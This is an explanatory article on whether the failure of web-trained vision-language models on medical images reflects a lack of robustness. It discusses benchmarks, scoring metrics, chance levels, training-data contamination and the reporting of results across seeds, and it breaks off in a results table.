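# Domain shift from natural to medical images as a robustness test for vision-language models, and the reporting of results across random seeds

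## Vision-language models, medical image benchmarks and how they are scored

A vision-language model is trained on images paired with text, and can match the two or answer questions about an image. The best-known ones were trained on web photographs and their captions. Medical images look very different from those photographs, and the accompanying text differs too, so researchers often use them to test whether what a model learned carries over to unfamiliar data. A domain shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. Researchers call a model robust if it keeps most of its performance despite such a shift.

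The results of such tests usually appear as single lines in a table. For example, *Prompt-Anchored Residual Adaptation for Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that BiomedCoOp, a method for adapting the medical model BiomedCLIP to a new task, scored 71.86 ± 1.61 with 16 labelled images per class. The 71.86 is the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over 11 medical datasets.

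For each of the 11 datasets, Kang and colleagues drew 20 different sets of labelled images, adapted the model to each set, and computed the standard deviation of the 20 accuracies. The 1.61 after the ± is the average of those 11 standard deviations. It measures how much the accuracy on one dataset typically varies with the choice of labelled images. It is not a margin of error for the 71.86, and it does not indicate how well the method would do on a new dataset.

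Other papers use the same sign for other quantities. *Geometry-Aware Distillation for Prompt Tuning Biomedical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it for the standard deviation over three runs. Each run is one complete execution of adaptation and testing under one random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). In the retrieval results of *Beyond Symmetric Alignment* (Gambetti, Soares and colleagues, 2026), it is the spread across 13 different models, not across seeds.

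### Learning from images and captions

Most of the models in this field descend from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into an embedding (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a caption into another list of the same length. The two lists are unrelated until training makes them comparable.

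It works on batches of image-caption pairs. With four pairs in a batch there are 16 possible combinations of an image and a caption, of which four are true pairs and 12 are mismatches. The program computes a similarity for all 16, then adjusts both encoders so that the four true pairs score higher and the 12 mismatches lower. In symbols, if s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

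−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. A second term does the same for each caption across all the images. This is contrastive training. Nobody has to sort the pictures into classes beforehand, because the caption that came with the picture does that work. The task is also easier than predicting a caption word by word: the model only has to find which caption belongs to which image.

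OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs, nearly all of them ordinary web material. Medical models are trained the same way on other data, often starting from CLIP's weights. According to Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million figures and captions from the PubMed Central archive of biomedical articles, and MedCLIP mostly on chest X-rays and retinal images. They also list MedMNIST, a popular collection of medical test images, among the training data of a third medical model, UniMed-CLIP. This matters when a table ranks these models together, because images of a kind that one model has trained on may be a domain shift for another.

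### Zero-shot use, few-shot adaptation and generated answers

In zero-shot classification, a contrastive model classifies images without further training or any labelled examples from the task. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each description into an embedding, and the image encoder does the same for the image. The model predicts the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding, which is the dot product of the two embeddings divided by the product of their magnitudes.

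In an invented example, a model compares a retinal photograph with three descriptions and computes similarities of 0.24 for "healthy retina", 0.27 for "diabetic retinopathy" and 0.21 for "glaucoma". It chooses diabetic retinopathy because it has the highest similarity. To turn the similarities into probabilities, the program divides each by the temperature, exponentiates, and rescales the results to add up to one. Diabetic retinopathy gets a probability of 95% at a temperature of 0.01 and 44% at a temperature of 0.1. This change doesn't affect accuracy, because the chosen class stays the same, but it matters to anyone who relies on the model's stated confidence. Since the model always chooses the class with the highest similarity, it would return one of the three retinal classes even for a picture of a cat.

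The wording of the class descriptions is part of the classifier. Imam and colleagues put a phrase naming the type of image in front of each class name. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 50 descriptions per class and averaged their embeddings. Two papers can therefore report different zero-shot accuracies for the same model on the same images without either being wrong.

Few-shot adaptation adjusts a pretrained model with a small number of labelled images per class. Those images form the support set, and the usual sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 per class. A random draw normally picks them, which is one of the things a seed can control. The methods differ in what they change:

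- Learned prompts replace the words around the class name with lists of numbers, which training then tunes. Both encoders stay frozen. CoOp and its medical descendant BiomedCoOp work this way.
- Adapters add a small trainable component on top of the frozen model, or, in the case of Tip-Adapter, a store of support images against which to compare each new one.
- Low-rank updates add to a large weight matrix the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and a rank of 16, that means training 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824.

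Adapting a model on a few labelled images can lower its score. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, unadapted BiomedCLIP averaged 54.35% over the 11 datasets. With one labelled image per class, eight of the 13 adaptation methods scored below that; CoOp, for example, averaged 50.12%. With 16 images per class, all 13 scored above it. Adaptation can also make a model worse at classes it was not adapted on. In a standard test for this, called base-to-novel, researchers adapt the model on some of a dataset's classes and score it separately on the others. On those other classes, BiomedCLIP averaged 79.91% without adaptation and 68.59% after CoOp had tuned its prompts.

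The amount of training data described as "few-shot" also varies. *BiomedAP* (2026) uses from 1 to 16 images per class, while Imam and colleagues tuned on 1%, 3%, 7% or 10% of the training images. Ten percent of the retinal scans in MedMNIST would be about 9,700 images, compared with 64 if 16 were used for each of the four classes. Ten percent of its breast ultrasound set would be about 55 images.

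Generative models instead take an image and a question and write an answer word by word. *CXR-LLaVA* was built to interpret chest X-rays, and its developers gathered 592,580 frontal images for it, 217,699 of them with free-text reports. Med-Flamingo is a general model trained further on medical publications and textbooks. Researchers test such models on sets of questions about medical images, including VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PMC-VQA. Questions with fixed options are as easy to mark as a classification task, but open answers need a human judge or an agreed rule for comparing texts. For example, Rückert, Bloch and colleagues (2024), in *ROCOv2*, cite a gain of up to 20% in clinicians' ratings for Med-Flamingo.

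### The images and the datasets

Medical images come in many kinds that have very little in common. An X-ray is a grey shadow picture of the body. Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray views into cross-sections, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces cross-sections from radio signals in a strong magnetic field. Ultrasound builds a grainy picture from echoes. Histology slides show thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Eye clinics use color photographs of the retina (fundus photographs) and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans with light to show the retina's layers from the side. Dermatoscopy gives magnified photographs of the skin and endoscopy gives color views from inside the gut, both made with ordinary cameras. A CT scan starts out as a set of measurements, and someone has to decide which range of them to spread between black and white before a vision-language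 model can take it in.

Five collections supply most of the results.

| Collection | Contents | Size | What comes with each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMNIST v2, flat images | 12 datasets, from chest X-rays to blood cells | 708,069 images | Class labels |
| MediMeta | 19 datasets with 54 tasks | 399,742 images | Class labels |
| BiomedCoOp benchmark | 11 datasets, including MRI and endoscopy | 780 to 109,308 images per dataset | Class labels |
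| ROCO and ROCOv2 | Radiology figures from open-access articles | 81,825 and 79,789 images | The figure's caption |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-rays from one Boston hospital | 377,110 images | A radiologist's report |

MedMNIST is the most convenient of these benchmarks and the furthest from clinical practice. In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) shrank every image to 28 by 28 pixels, which reduced a chest X-ray from about a million pixels to 784. They warn against clinical use for that reason. Versions at 64, 128 and 224 pixels now exist too (*Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data*, 2025), so a table that lists only "MedMNIST" does not identify the image size.

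Woerner, Jaques and Baumgartner (2024) introduced MedIMeta (spelled MediMeta in most later papers), a collection of images at 224 pixels, the size most pretrained models expect. They also found that some crops in MedMNIST had cut away the diseased part of the image, and that some of its datasets may have images of the same person in both the training and test sets. Yang and colleagues had stated that they split by patient wherever the source offered no split, so any such overlap may come from the sources. Wherever it came from, it would inflate the test scores of any model adapted on the training set.

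MediMeta and MedMNIST take their colon tissue, chest X-ray, skin lesion and abdominal CT images from the same public sources, so a model doing well on both is weaker evidence than success on two independent benchmarks. The BiomedCoOp benchmark also overlaps with them, since it includes the skin and OCT sets of MedMNIST.

Researchers use ROCO and MIMIC-CXR mainly for matching images to text. ROCO's captions were written for journal readers and describe figures that the articles' authors chose to show, while MIMIC-CXR's reports come from routine care. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes 227,835 studies of 65,379 patients who had come through a single emergency department. The dataset includes the badly positioned and awkwardly cropped images that daily practice produces. Researchers fine-tuned CLIP on ROCO to make PubMedCLIP,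 so ROCO is familiar material for that model.

### Scores and chance level

Five scores recur in this literature.

- Accuracy is the share of test images that the model puts in the right class.
- Macro-F1 first computes, for each class, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the images given that label deserve it) and recall (how many of the images that deserve it get it), and then averages over the classes, so that a rare disease counts as much as a common one.
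- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.
- Recall at 1 is the share of queries for which the true partner, the caption of an image or the image of a caption, comes first in the ranking. An almost identical report about another patient counts as a miss.
- Expected calibration error groups predictions by the model's stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by their size. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, that group's gap is 20 points.

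Robustness studies also use measures derived from these, such as mean corruption error, which compares a model's errors on artificially degraded images with those of a baseline model.

The five metrics are hard to interpret without their chance levels, the scores of a predictor that ignores the image. For accuracy with equally common classes, chance is one divided by the number of classes, so 25% for four classes and 50% for two. When the classes are unequal, always naming the most common one does better than guessing evenly, so the baseline is that class's share of the test images. For AUROC, chance is 0.5 regardless of class balance. For recall at 1, it is one divided by the number of candidates, if each query has one match. Calibration error has no useful chance level, because a model that always names the most common class, with confidence equal to that class's share, scores a perfect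 zero.

Accuracy alone can mislead on DermaMNIST, the skin set of MedMNIST, because most of the images belong to one of its seven classes. In the test set used by Kang and colleagues, 4,693 of the 7,008 images (66.97%) show an ordinary mole. The best of the methods they compared averaged 59.23% accuracy over the five support-set sizes, well above the 14.3% expected from random guessing but below the 66.97% that a program would get by answering "mole" every time. On macro-F1, the same program would score about 11.5%, far below the 27.05% of that best method and the 33.71% of Kang and colleagues' own method. The models therefore did learn something about the rarer classes, which would not be visible from accuracy alone.

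Yang and colleagues considered accuracy a good measure for MedMNIST because they saw no severe imbalance in it, but the skin dataset and their own chest X-ray results seem to contradict this. The chest X-ray task is to mark each of 14 findings as present or absent. Their four standard neural networks all scored an accuracy of 0.947 or 0.948 on it, but an AUROC of only about 0.77. Accuracy is probably high because most findings are absent from most X-rays, so a model that always answered "absent" would be right nearly every time.

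## What changes between natural photographs and medical images

Let X be an image, Y its class and T the accompanying text. The probability distribution P_train(X, Y, T) describes how often each combination of the three occurs in a model's training data, and P_test(X, Y, T) does the same for the test data. There is a domain shift whenever the two distributions differ. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) defines this mismatch in the same way for images and labels, but calls it dataset shift. It reserves "domain shift" for a change of scanner or imaging method, so the term can have a narrower meaning in medical papers.

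Web captions have no class labels, so for web data Y must mean whatever the caption names. Four parts of the distribution can then change, and moving from web photographs to medical images changes all four.

- **The images, P(X).** X-rays and stained tissue are a tiny part of the web and the whole of a medical test set.
- **The classes, P(Y).** Atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, is one of five equally common classes in a chest X-ray test discussed below. Web captions rarely mention it.
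- **The labels given the image, P(Y | X).** A web caption under a chest X-ray may say only that it is an X-ray, while a benchmark asks for the disease.
- **The text given the image, P(T | X).** *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes a public set of 5.85 billion web image-text pairs, shows a picture of a dog in the snow with the caption "sun snow dog". A dental X-ray in ROCO has the caption "OPG showing a well defined corticated radiolucency", meaning a dark area with a dense bony rim on a panoramic view of the jaws.

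Covariate shift occurs when P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies differences between scanners and patient populations as covariate shift, and describes pretrained models as well suited to it because the low-level structure of the images carries over. Moving from web photographs to medical images is a harder case because the labels and the text change too.

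### Differences in the images

Medical images tend to be smoother than photographs. Imam and colleagues compared the two with the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. The medical images had a larger share of broad patterns, or low-frequency content. Corrupting the medical images with noise, blur and similar damage raised this share further, so we can't distinguish an unfamiliar kind of image from a damaged one by frequency content alone.

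Color also means something different in medical images. X-rays, CT and MRI are greyscale, and in histology most of the color comes from the stain. CT and MRI scans are also volumes, while most vision-language models take flat images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes Google's medical model MedGemma, which was trained on single slices of CT and MRI scans rather than on the volumes. A radiologist scrolls through neighbouring slices to see whether a round spot is a nodule or a blood vessel in cross-section. A model given one slice doesn't have that evidence, even if the label depends on it.

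The part of the image that decides the class is often small. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, measured this indirectly with a quantity they call label sharpness:

K = max |yⱼ − yₖ| / ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖

Here xⱼ and xₖ are two images, ‖xⱼ − xₖ‖ is the distance between their pixel values, and the labels y are 0 or 1. The numerator is zero for two images of the same class, so K is one divided by the distance between the two most similar images with different labels. Konz and Mazurowski computed K on 1,000 images per dataset. K was typically about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for seven radiology datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for four natural image datasets, so the closest pair with different labels was about 2.5 times closer in radiology. A small tumor is enough to change the label of a breast MRI from healthy to cancer.

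Konz and Mazurowski also trained six standard neural networks on each dataset. With training sets of the same size and similar complexity, the networks did much worse on the radiology images. They think label sharpness explains part of the gap but allow for other causes. Pixel distance is a crude measure because any two chest X-rays share a layout, so they are close to each other whether or not the patients have the same disease.

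### Differences in the labels and the text

Almost anyone can check whether a photograph shows a dog, but medical labels need an expert, who sometimes needs more than the image. Castro and colleagues propose asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image before it was labelled. A dermatologist's label of "suspicious" would change, because it is based on looking at the image, but a biopsy result would not. Biopsy labels are more reliable, but doctors only take a biopsy when a lesion already looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels misrepresents skin lesions in general. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify this way, because the radiologist may have seen blood tests or other results before writing the report. The label may then record information that isn't in the image.

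The text differs in length and structure as well as vocabulary. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the text paired with an image in CLIP's training data was usually a full sentence and rarely a single word, and the text encoder takes at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). A radiology report can be longer than that, and much of it may describe normal or absent findings. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) dealt with this by training a CLIP-type model on short phrases that GPT-4 had extracted from clinical reports.

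Some evidence suggests that the text in medical datasets is a problem in its own right. Gambetti and colleagues compared the image and text embeddings of 13 general-purpose models on ROCO and MIMIC-CXR. The text embeddings tracked the main variation among the images better than the image embeddings tracked the main variation among the texts. On ordinary photographs and captions, each tracked the other about equally well. The difference may be because reports vary in ways that have no consistent counterpart in the image, such as in their severity terms and stock phrases about anatomy. Gambetti and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate this explanation from others.

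### Other kinds of shift

Several narrower shifts often go by the same name. They differ in what stays fixed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | Noise, blur, contrast or compression, at a chosen strength | The patients, the classes and the correct label of each image |
| New hospital or scanner | How the equipment renders the same anatomy | The diseases and, ideally, the rules for labelling them |
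| Disease prevalence | The share of images in each class | How each disease looks |
| New classes | The answers to choose from | Often the type of image |
| Web photographs to medical images | Images, classes, labels and text | The operation the model performs, which is matching an image to text |

Corruption is the most controlled of these experiments. A program damages the test images and changes nothing else, so any loss in accuracy comes from the damage.

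A change of hospital usually brings several kinds of shift at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) tested models on skin images from Australia and New Zealand after training on images from clinics in the United States. The equipment, patient demographics, disease frequency and seasons all differed between the two. The categories of shift also overlap by definition. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts the arrival of a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift, although for a classifier it is also a new class.

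A change in disease prevalence can alter a performance metric even if the model treats every image as before. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of images that show a disease and 80% of those that don't. If half of the test images show the disease, its accuracy is 85%, and 82% of its positive calls are right. If 5% show the disease, accuracy falls only to 80.5%, but the share of positive calls that are right falls to 19%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) states that the usual decision rule, choosing the class with the highest score, is also sensitive to prevalence because it relies on the scores being calibrated.

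If the new class frequencies are known, a standard correction is to weight each training example by its class's frequency in the test data divided by that class's frequency in the training data. A new class has no training examples to weight, so no weighting can help. Zero-shot classification uses a text description of the class instead, but this works only if the model has learned from other data what the things described look like.

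### Three hard cases

Whether a phone photograph of a skin lesion counts as a medical image depends on the definition. *MedICaT* (2020), a dataset of figures from scientific papers, counts only images that show the interior of the body, which excludes it. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese licensing exam questions for health professions, has a category for clinical photographs. A color picture of skin taken with an ordinary camera is close to ordinary web images. The shift is mostly in the labels, because the model has to give a diagnosis where a web caption might say "mole on arm". If a model fails on such photographs, greyscale and unfamiliar textures can't be the reason.

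PatchCamelyon, a common test of tumor detection, uses lymph node images of 96 by 96 pixels. A patch counts as positive if there is tumor tissue in the central 32 by 32 pixels, one ninth of its area. A patch with a tumor only near its edge therefore counts as normal, and a model that matches it to "a lymph node tumor" is marked wrong even though the description is correct. *LiT* (2021), which introduced another contrastive model, lists three alternative sets of descriptions for this dataset. They raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, but none mentions the centre. A model adapted on labelled patches can learn the rule from examples, while a zero-shot model has no way to learn it, so part of the gap between their scores is unrelated to how well either recognizes tumors.

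If a textbook X-ray in the test set was also in the web training data, the domain shift remains, because the definition compares whole distributions. The shared image could still inflate the score if the model learned the answer from its caption. When OpenAI looked for overlap between CLIP's training data and 35 test sets, one of the largest overlaps was in Country211, where the task is to name the country in which a photograph was taken. Duplicates of 21.5% of its images were in the training data, but this raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, possibly because the captions often didn't mention the place. Similarly, a model would probably learn little about the diagnosis from an X-ray captioned "Figure 3.2".

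Duplicates are also harder to identify among medical images. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million figures from biomedical articles for close matches to the images in the English version of SLAKE. One image encoder found an extremely close match for 19.8% of them and a stricter one for 4.2%. When Xu and colleagues examined the 20 images that met their strictest criterion, the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle but of different patients, with at most one unclear case.

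### Medical images in web training data

Web-scale training sets contain medical images. In 2022 the news site Ars Technica found thousands of photographs from patients' medical records in LAION-5B, according to Biometric Update's *private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset*. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* reports that the set also includes X-rays.

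The best counts of medical images in LAION are for histology. *Quilt-1M* (2023), a histology dataset, retrieved the 3,000 LAION-5B items most similar to each of 1,000 example pairs, then removed duplicates and non-English text. That left 22,682 pairs, or about ten per million of LAION-5B's 2.32 billion English pairs. OpenPath took 32,041 pairs from LAION, according to *STimage-1K4M*. Both figures are probably too low, since a similarity search finds only what resembles its examples.

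OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. If histology images made up the same share of it, ten per million, about 4,000 of the 400 million pairs would show histology. CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 pairs, and contrastive training only teaches a model to tell apart items in the same batch. About a quarter of the batches would contain a histology image, and about 4% would contain two or more. The model would therefore have had few chances to learn to tell one stained slide from another, despite training on thousands of them.

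Newer collections of whole web pages hold more medical material. *InfiMed2* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a classifier over three of them and retrieved 22.9 million medical documents, or 16.2 million after removing near-duplicates. The documents linked to 30 million images, of which 22.6 million could still be downloaded. These totals include any kind of image on a medical page, such as photographs of doctors and charts of vaccination rates, as well as scans. The classifier was right on 98.5% of 200 test documents, but half of those were medical. In a crawl with few medical pages, false positives would make up a larger share of what it retrieves.

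The web also contains well-described scans. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) gathered 219,558 images with clinicians' descriptions from Radiopaedia, a website where radiologists publish cases. Whether a given model trained on them depends on what its developers' crawler collected and which text it kept with each image.

### Does failure on medical images show a lack of robustness?

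A common argument runs from a low score on medical images to the conclusion that a general-purpose model is not robust. It needs three premises:

1. The medical images lie outside the model's training data.
2. The score reflects how the model handles the images, and not how the researchers worded the classes.
3. Apart from the change in the data, the task is the same as before.

Web data include X-rays and histology slides, so it is too strong to say that medical images are absent from training. It is safe to say that they are rare, which still makes the test a domain shift but makes the failure less specific to medicine. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that models need exponentially more examples of a concept for a steady gain in accuracy on it, and that they do worst on concepts missing from the training data. If so, a model should do badly on rare diseases for the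 same reason that it does badly on rare plants.

The wording of the classes can decide the result almost entirely. *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) tested a small version of CLIP on chest X-rays with five possible findings. The model was right on 94.5% of the images with pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 2.5% of those with an enlarged heart, and none of those with the other three findings. Its overall accuracy was 19.4%, where guessing would give 20%. The most likely explanation is that the model matched the words "pleural effusion" most closely to chest X-rays in general, so it chose them for nearly every image. Rewording one of the other findings might have made the model choose that finding for nearly every image instead. The result shows that this version of CLIP can't use these descriptions to tell the findings apart, but not whether the fault lies in the image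 encoder, the text encoder or the choice of words.

A related weakness of generative models is that they can sometimes guess an answer from the question alone. *JMed48k* records which images belong to each question, so researchers can test for this by asking the same question with and without them. If the score barely changes, it provides little evidence of how the model handles medical images.

The third premise is the most disputed. OpenAI's researchers distinguished testing robustness from testing whether a model has learned a task. They considered CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of everyday things such as cats and trucks, mostly a test of robustness. For detecting tumors in lymph nodes, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* questions whether a zero-shot test is meaningful, since almost no human could do the task without training either. On this view,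 diagnosis is a new task, and a model that fails at it lacks knowledge but may still be robust.

The argument for calling the move to medical images a domain shift is that the model's task stays the same. CLIP learned to match images with text, and radiology reports are text. Retrieving the right caption for a ROCO figure is the training task with new image-text pairs. Users of a general-purpose model will also enter disease names, whether or not its developers consider that a fair test.

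For zero-shot diagnosis, the "new task" view seems stronger. Castro and colleagues point out that if nothing limits how training and test data differ, performance can be arbitrarily poor, however much the model learns from the training data. It therefore makes sense to demand robustness only where the model has already learned something that should carry over, and handwritten digits are a better example of this than tumors. CLIP reads digitally rendered text well, and anyone who can read printed numbers can read handwritten ones. But CLIP got only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST right, fewer than a simple classifier working on raw pixels, and OpenAI found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data.

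Some medical tests check whether a model can still do a task it has already learned when the images change. A general-purpose model that can identify clean X-rays and MRI scans should still identify them when they are blurred. A medical model that has learned to recognize pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and reports should recognize it at another hospital. If either model fails, missing medical knowledge is a much less convincing explanation.

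## How far models trained on web captions fall on medical images

PatchCamelyon, the set of lymph node patches with and without tumors, was the only medical dataset among the 27 in OpenAI's main 2021 tests of CLIP. Without labelled examples, a large version of CLIP (ViT-L/14) got 58.8% of the patches right and a smaller one (ViT-B/16) got 48.1%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI also measured how much the image encoders had learned, independent of the class descriptions. It froze them and trained a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the encoder's output, on 294,912 labelled patches. The same two encoders then reached 85.8% and 83.5%. Training on labels raised the larger encoder's score by 27 percentage points over using class descriptions, compared with only 8.6 points (75.3% to 83.9%) on ImageNet, a standard set of web photographs.

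The encoder's output separated tumors from normal tissue fairly well, but classification with the class descriptions used little of this information. Part of the 27-point difference comes from PatchCamelyon's rule that only the centre of a patch determines its label, which a zero-shot model has no way to learn.

Contrastive models have since been trained on billions of image-caption pairs instead of 400 million. They classify everyday photographs very well, but their accuracy on some medical images is still close to chance. The table gives the zero-shot accuracy of a ViT-L/14 model trained on two billion LAION pairs, and the average accuracy of four small generative models with about seven billion parameters each.

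| Images | Classes | Guessing | CLIP trained on LAION | Small generative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday human actions (Stanford40) | 40 | 2.5% | 91.9% | – |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 10% | 38.7% | 40.3% |
| Kidney tissue (TissueMNIST) | 8 | 12.5% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Pathology slides (PathMNIST) | 9 | 11.1% | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 8 | 12.5% | 5.9% | 15.4% |

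Satellite images also cause a large drop, so unfamiliar images can be a problem even when they aren't medical. But both types of model still did about four times better than guessing on satellite images, and neither came close to that on tissue or cells. The standard MedMNIST images are only 28 pixels wide, so missing detail may explain part of the difference. CLIP's 5.9% on blood cells is less than half of what guessing would give. A model could score that low by labeling nearly every cell as one rare type.

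### Matching images to captions

Classification scores depend heavily on how researchers word the classes. Retrieval avoids this problem because it uses the captions that come with the images. Gambetti and colleagues used retrieval to compare 15 models on two datasets of everyday photographs, MS-COCO 2014 and Flickr30k, and two of medical images, ROCO and MIMIC-CXR. Thirteen were general-purpose models with about 150 million to over a billion parameters, including versions of CLIP, SigLIP and MetaCLIP. The other two were medical models, PubMedCLIP and the pathology model PLIP.

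The table shows recall at 1, averaged over the 13 general-purpose models.

| Dataset | Finding an image's text | Finding a text's image |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | 0.873 | 0.717 |
| MS-COCO 2014 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| ROCO | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the first column, recall differs by 0.684 between the two photograph datasets, Flickr30k and COCO, but by only 0.148 between COCO and ROCO, a medical dataset. Even as a ratio, the fall from Flickr30k to COCO is as large as the fall from COCO to ROCO, a factor of 4.6 in both cases. The 96% fall in average recall from photographs (0.531) to medical images (about 0.02) is therefore misleading. Both photograph datasets pair everyday scenes with human-written captions, so something other than subject matter must have a large effect on recall.

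The number of candidates is a likely cause. To count as a success, the true caption has to beat every other caption in the pool. Suppose it loses to any given wrong caption with probability e, and that the comparisons are independent. With N candidates, recall at 1 is then

(1 − e)^(N − 1)

If e is one in 10,000, recall is 0.90 with 1,000 candidates, 0.61 with 5,000 and 0.44 with 8,200, although the model is equally good in all three cases.

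Gambetti and colleagues don't give the number of candidates for any of the four datasets. The usual Flickr30k test has 1,000 images, the usual COCO test has 5,000, and ROCO's test split has about 8,200. If those are the candidate counts, the formula gives an e of 1.4 in 10,000 for Flickr30k, 3.3 in 10,000 for COCO and 3.9 in 10,000 for ROCO, which would make ROCO barely harder than COCO.

However, 0.189 is low for the usual COCO test, on which OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 0.584. Gambetti and colleagues may have used a larger pool. If they used all 40,504 images in the COCO validation set, e would be only 0.4 in 10,000, about a tenth of the value for ROCO. These figures are rough illustrations, since real comparisons aren't independent and COCO has several captions per photograph. Depending on the missing numbers, ROCO could have been slightly harder for the models than COCO or far harder.

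The MIMIC-CXR result is easier to interpret. A recall of 0.000 means less than 0.0005, and guessing among the 5,159 images of the official test split would give 0.0002. The models therefore did no measurably better than chance at picking the exact report, which is very hard because many chest X-rays look alike and so do many reports, especially normal ones.

PubMedCLIP and PLIP also scored 0.000 on MIMIC-CXR, so a lack of medical training can't be the whole explanation. On ROCO, PubMedCLIP's recall was 0.047, barely above the general-purpose average of 0.041, even though its developers had fine-tuned it on ROCO. The standard deviation across the 13 general-purpose models was 0.031, so at least one of them must have scored higher than PubMedCLIP. PLIP scored 0.002, but it is a pathology model and ROCO contains radiology images, so the test involves a domain shift for PLIP too.

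### The Spectral Alignment Score

Low recall doesn't tell us whether the image encoder or the text encoder is at fault. Gambetti and colleagues designed the Spectral Alignment Score (SAS) to investigate this. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the directions in which the image embeddings vary most. These are the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along direction k.
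2. Project the image and text embeddings onto each direction, and compute the correlation ρₖ between the images' positions and their captions' positions.
3. Keep the tenth of the directions with the highest variance, and average the absolute correlations, weighted by variance:

S = Σₖ λₖ|ρₖ| / Σₖ λₖ

For example, two directions with variances of 3 and 1 and correlations of 0.8 and 0.4 give a score of (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4) / 4 = 0.7. The main directions of the text embeddings give a second score in the same way. The first score is higher than the second when the text embeddings follow the main variation among the images better than the image embeddings follow the main variation among the texts.

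The two scores were about equal on photographs, averaging 0.598 and 0.606, but fell to 0.280 and 0.231 on medical images. The first score was higher for all 13 general-purpose models on both medical datasets, by an average of 0.082 on ROCO and 0.015 on MIMIC-CXR.

Gambetti and colleagues conclude that medical images contain richer structure than their accompanying reports. But SAS compares embeddings, not the images and reports themselves, so the imbalance may come from how web-trained encoders process radiology rather than from anything the reports leave out.

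The paper also reports inconsistent figures. In its case study of dental X-rays, the large version of CLIP scores 0.905 and 0.366 on ROCO, a difference of 0.54. But the average difference over the 13 models was 0.082 with a standard deviation of 0.022, and no set of 13 values with that mean and standard deviation could include 0.54. Either the case study used a different calculation or one of the figures is wrong.

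Eight of the paper's ten alignment measures got worse on medical data. The simplest measure, the difference in cosine similarity between true and mismatched image-caption pairs, shrank from 0.202 to 0.039, so the true caption hardly stood out from the others.

CORAL, which measures the distance between the covariance matrices of the image and text embeddings, improved instead, falling from 0.078 to 0.057 (lower is better). Gambetti and colleagues still count it among nine measures that detect degradation, although it changed in the wrong direction. This may be because the model gives all X-rays similar embeddings and all reports similar embeddings. Both covariance matrices would then be small, and so would the distance between them, even if the model couldn't match a single X-ray to its report.

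The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The significance tests compare 26 model-dataset pairs for medical images with 26 for photographs, but each group includes only two datasets. A rank test on the four dataset averages couldn't give a two-sided p-value below one in three, however large the difference.

The same issue affects the claim that SAS predicts retrieval. The rank correlation between SAS and retrieval was 0.969 across the 26 medical combinations. But the difference between datasets alone would produce a correlation of about 0.75 if every ROCO result ranked above every MIMIC-CXR result on both measures and the models were in random order within each dataset. On photographs, the measured correlation was −0.540. PubMedCLIP also casts doubt on the claim, because its SAS on ROCO was 0.612, about the average for general-purpose models on photographs, yet it found the right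 caption less than 5% of the time.

### Zero-shot diagnosis

Retrieval tests whether a model can find one particular caption. Diagnosis has only a few possible answers, but the differences between the images can be much subtler. In *MedP-CLIP*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP with eight medical models on four datasets. One of the eight was their own MedP-CLIP, trained on 6.4 million medical images with marked regions. The table shows CLIP, MedP-CLIP and three of the other medical models.

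| Model | COVID-19 (CT) | Knee ligament (MRI) | Lung cancer type (CT) | Glaucoma (fundus) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 43.75% |
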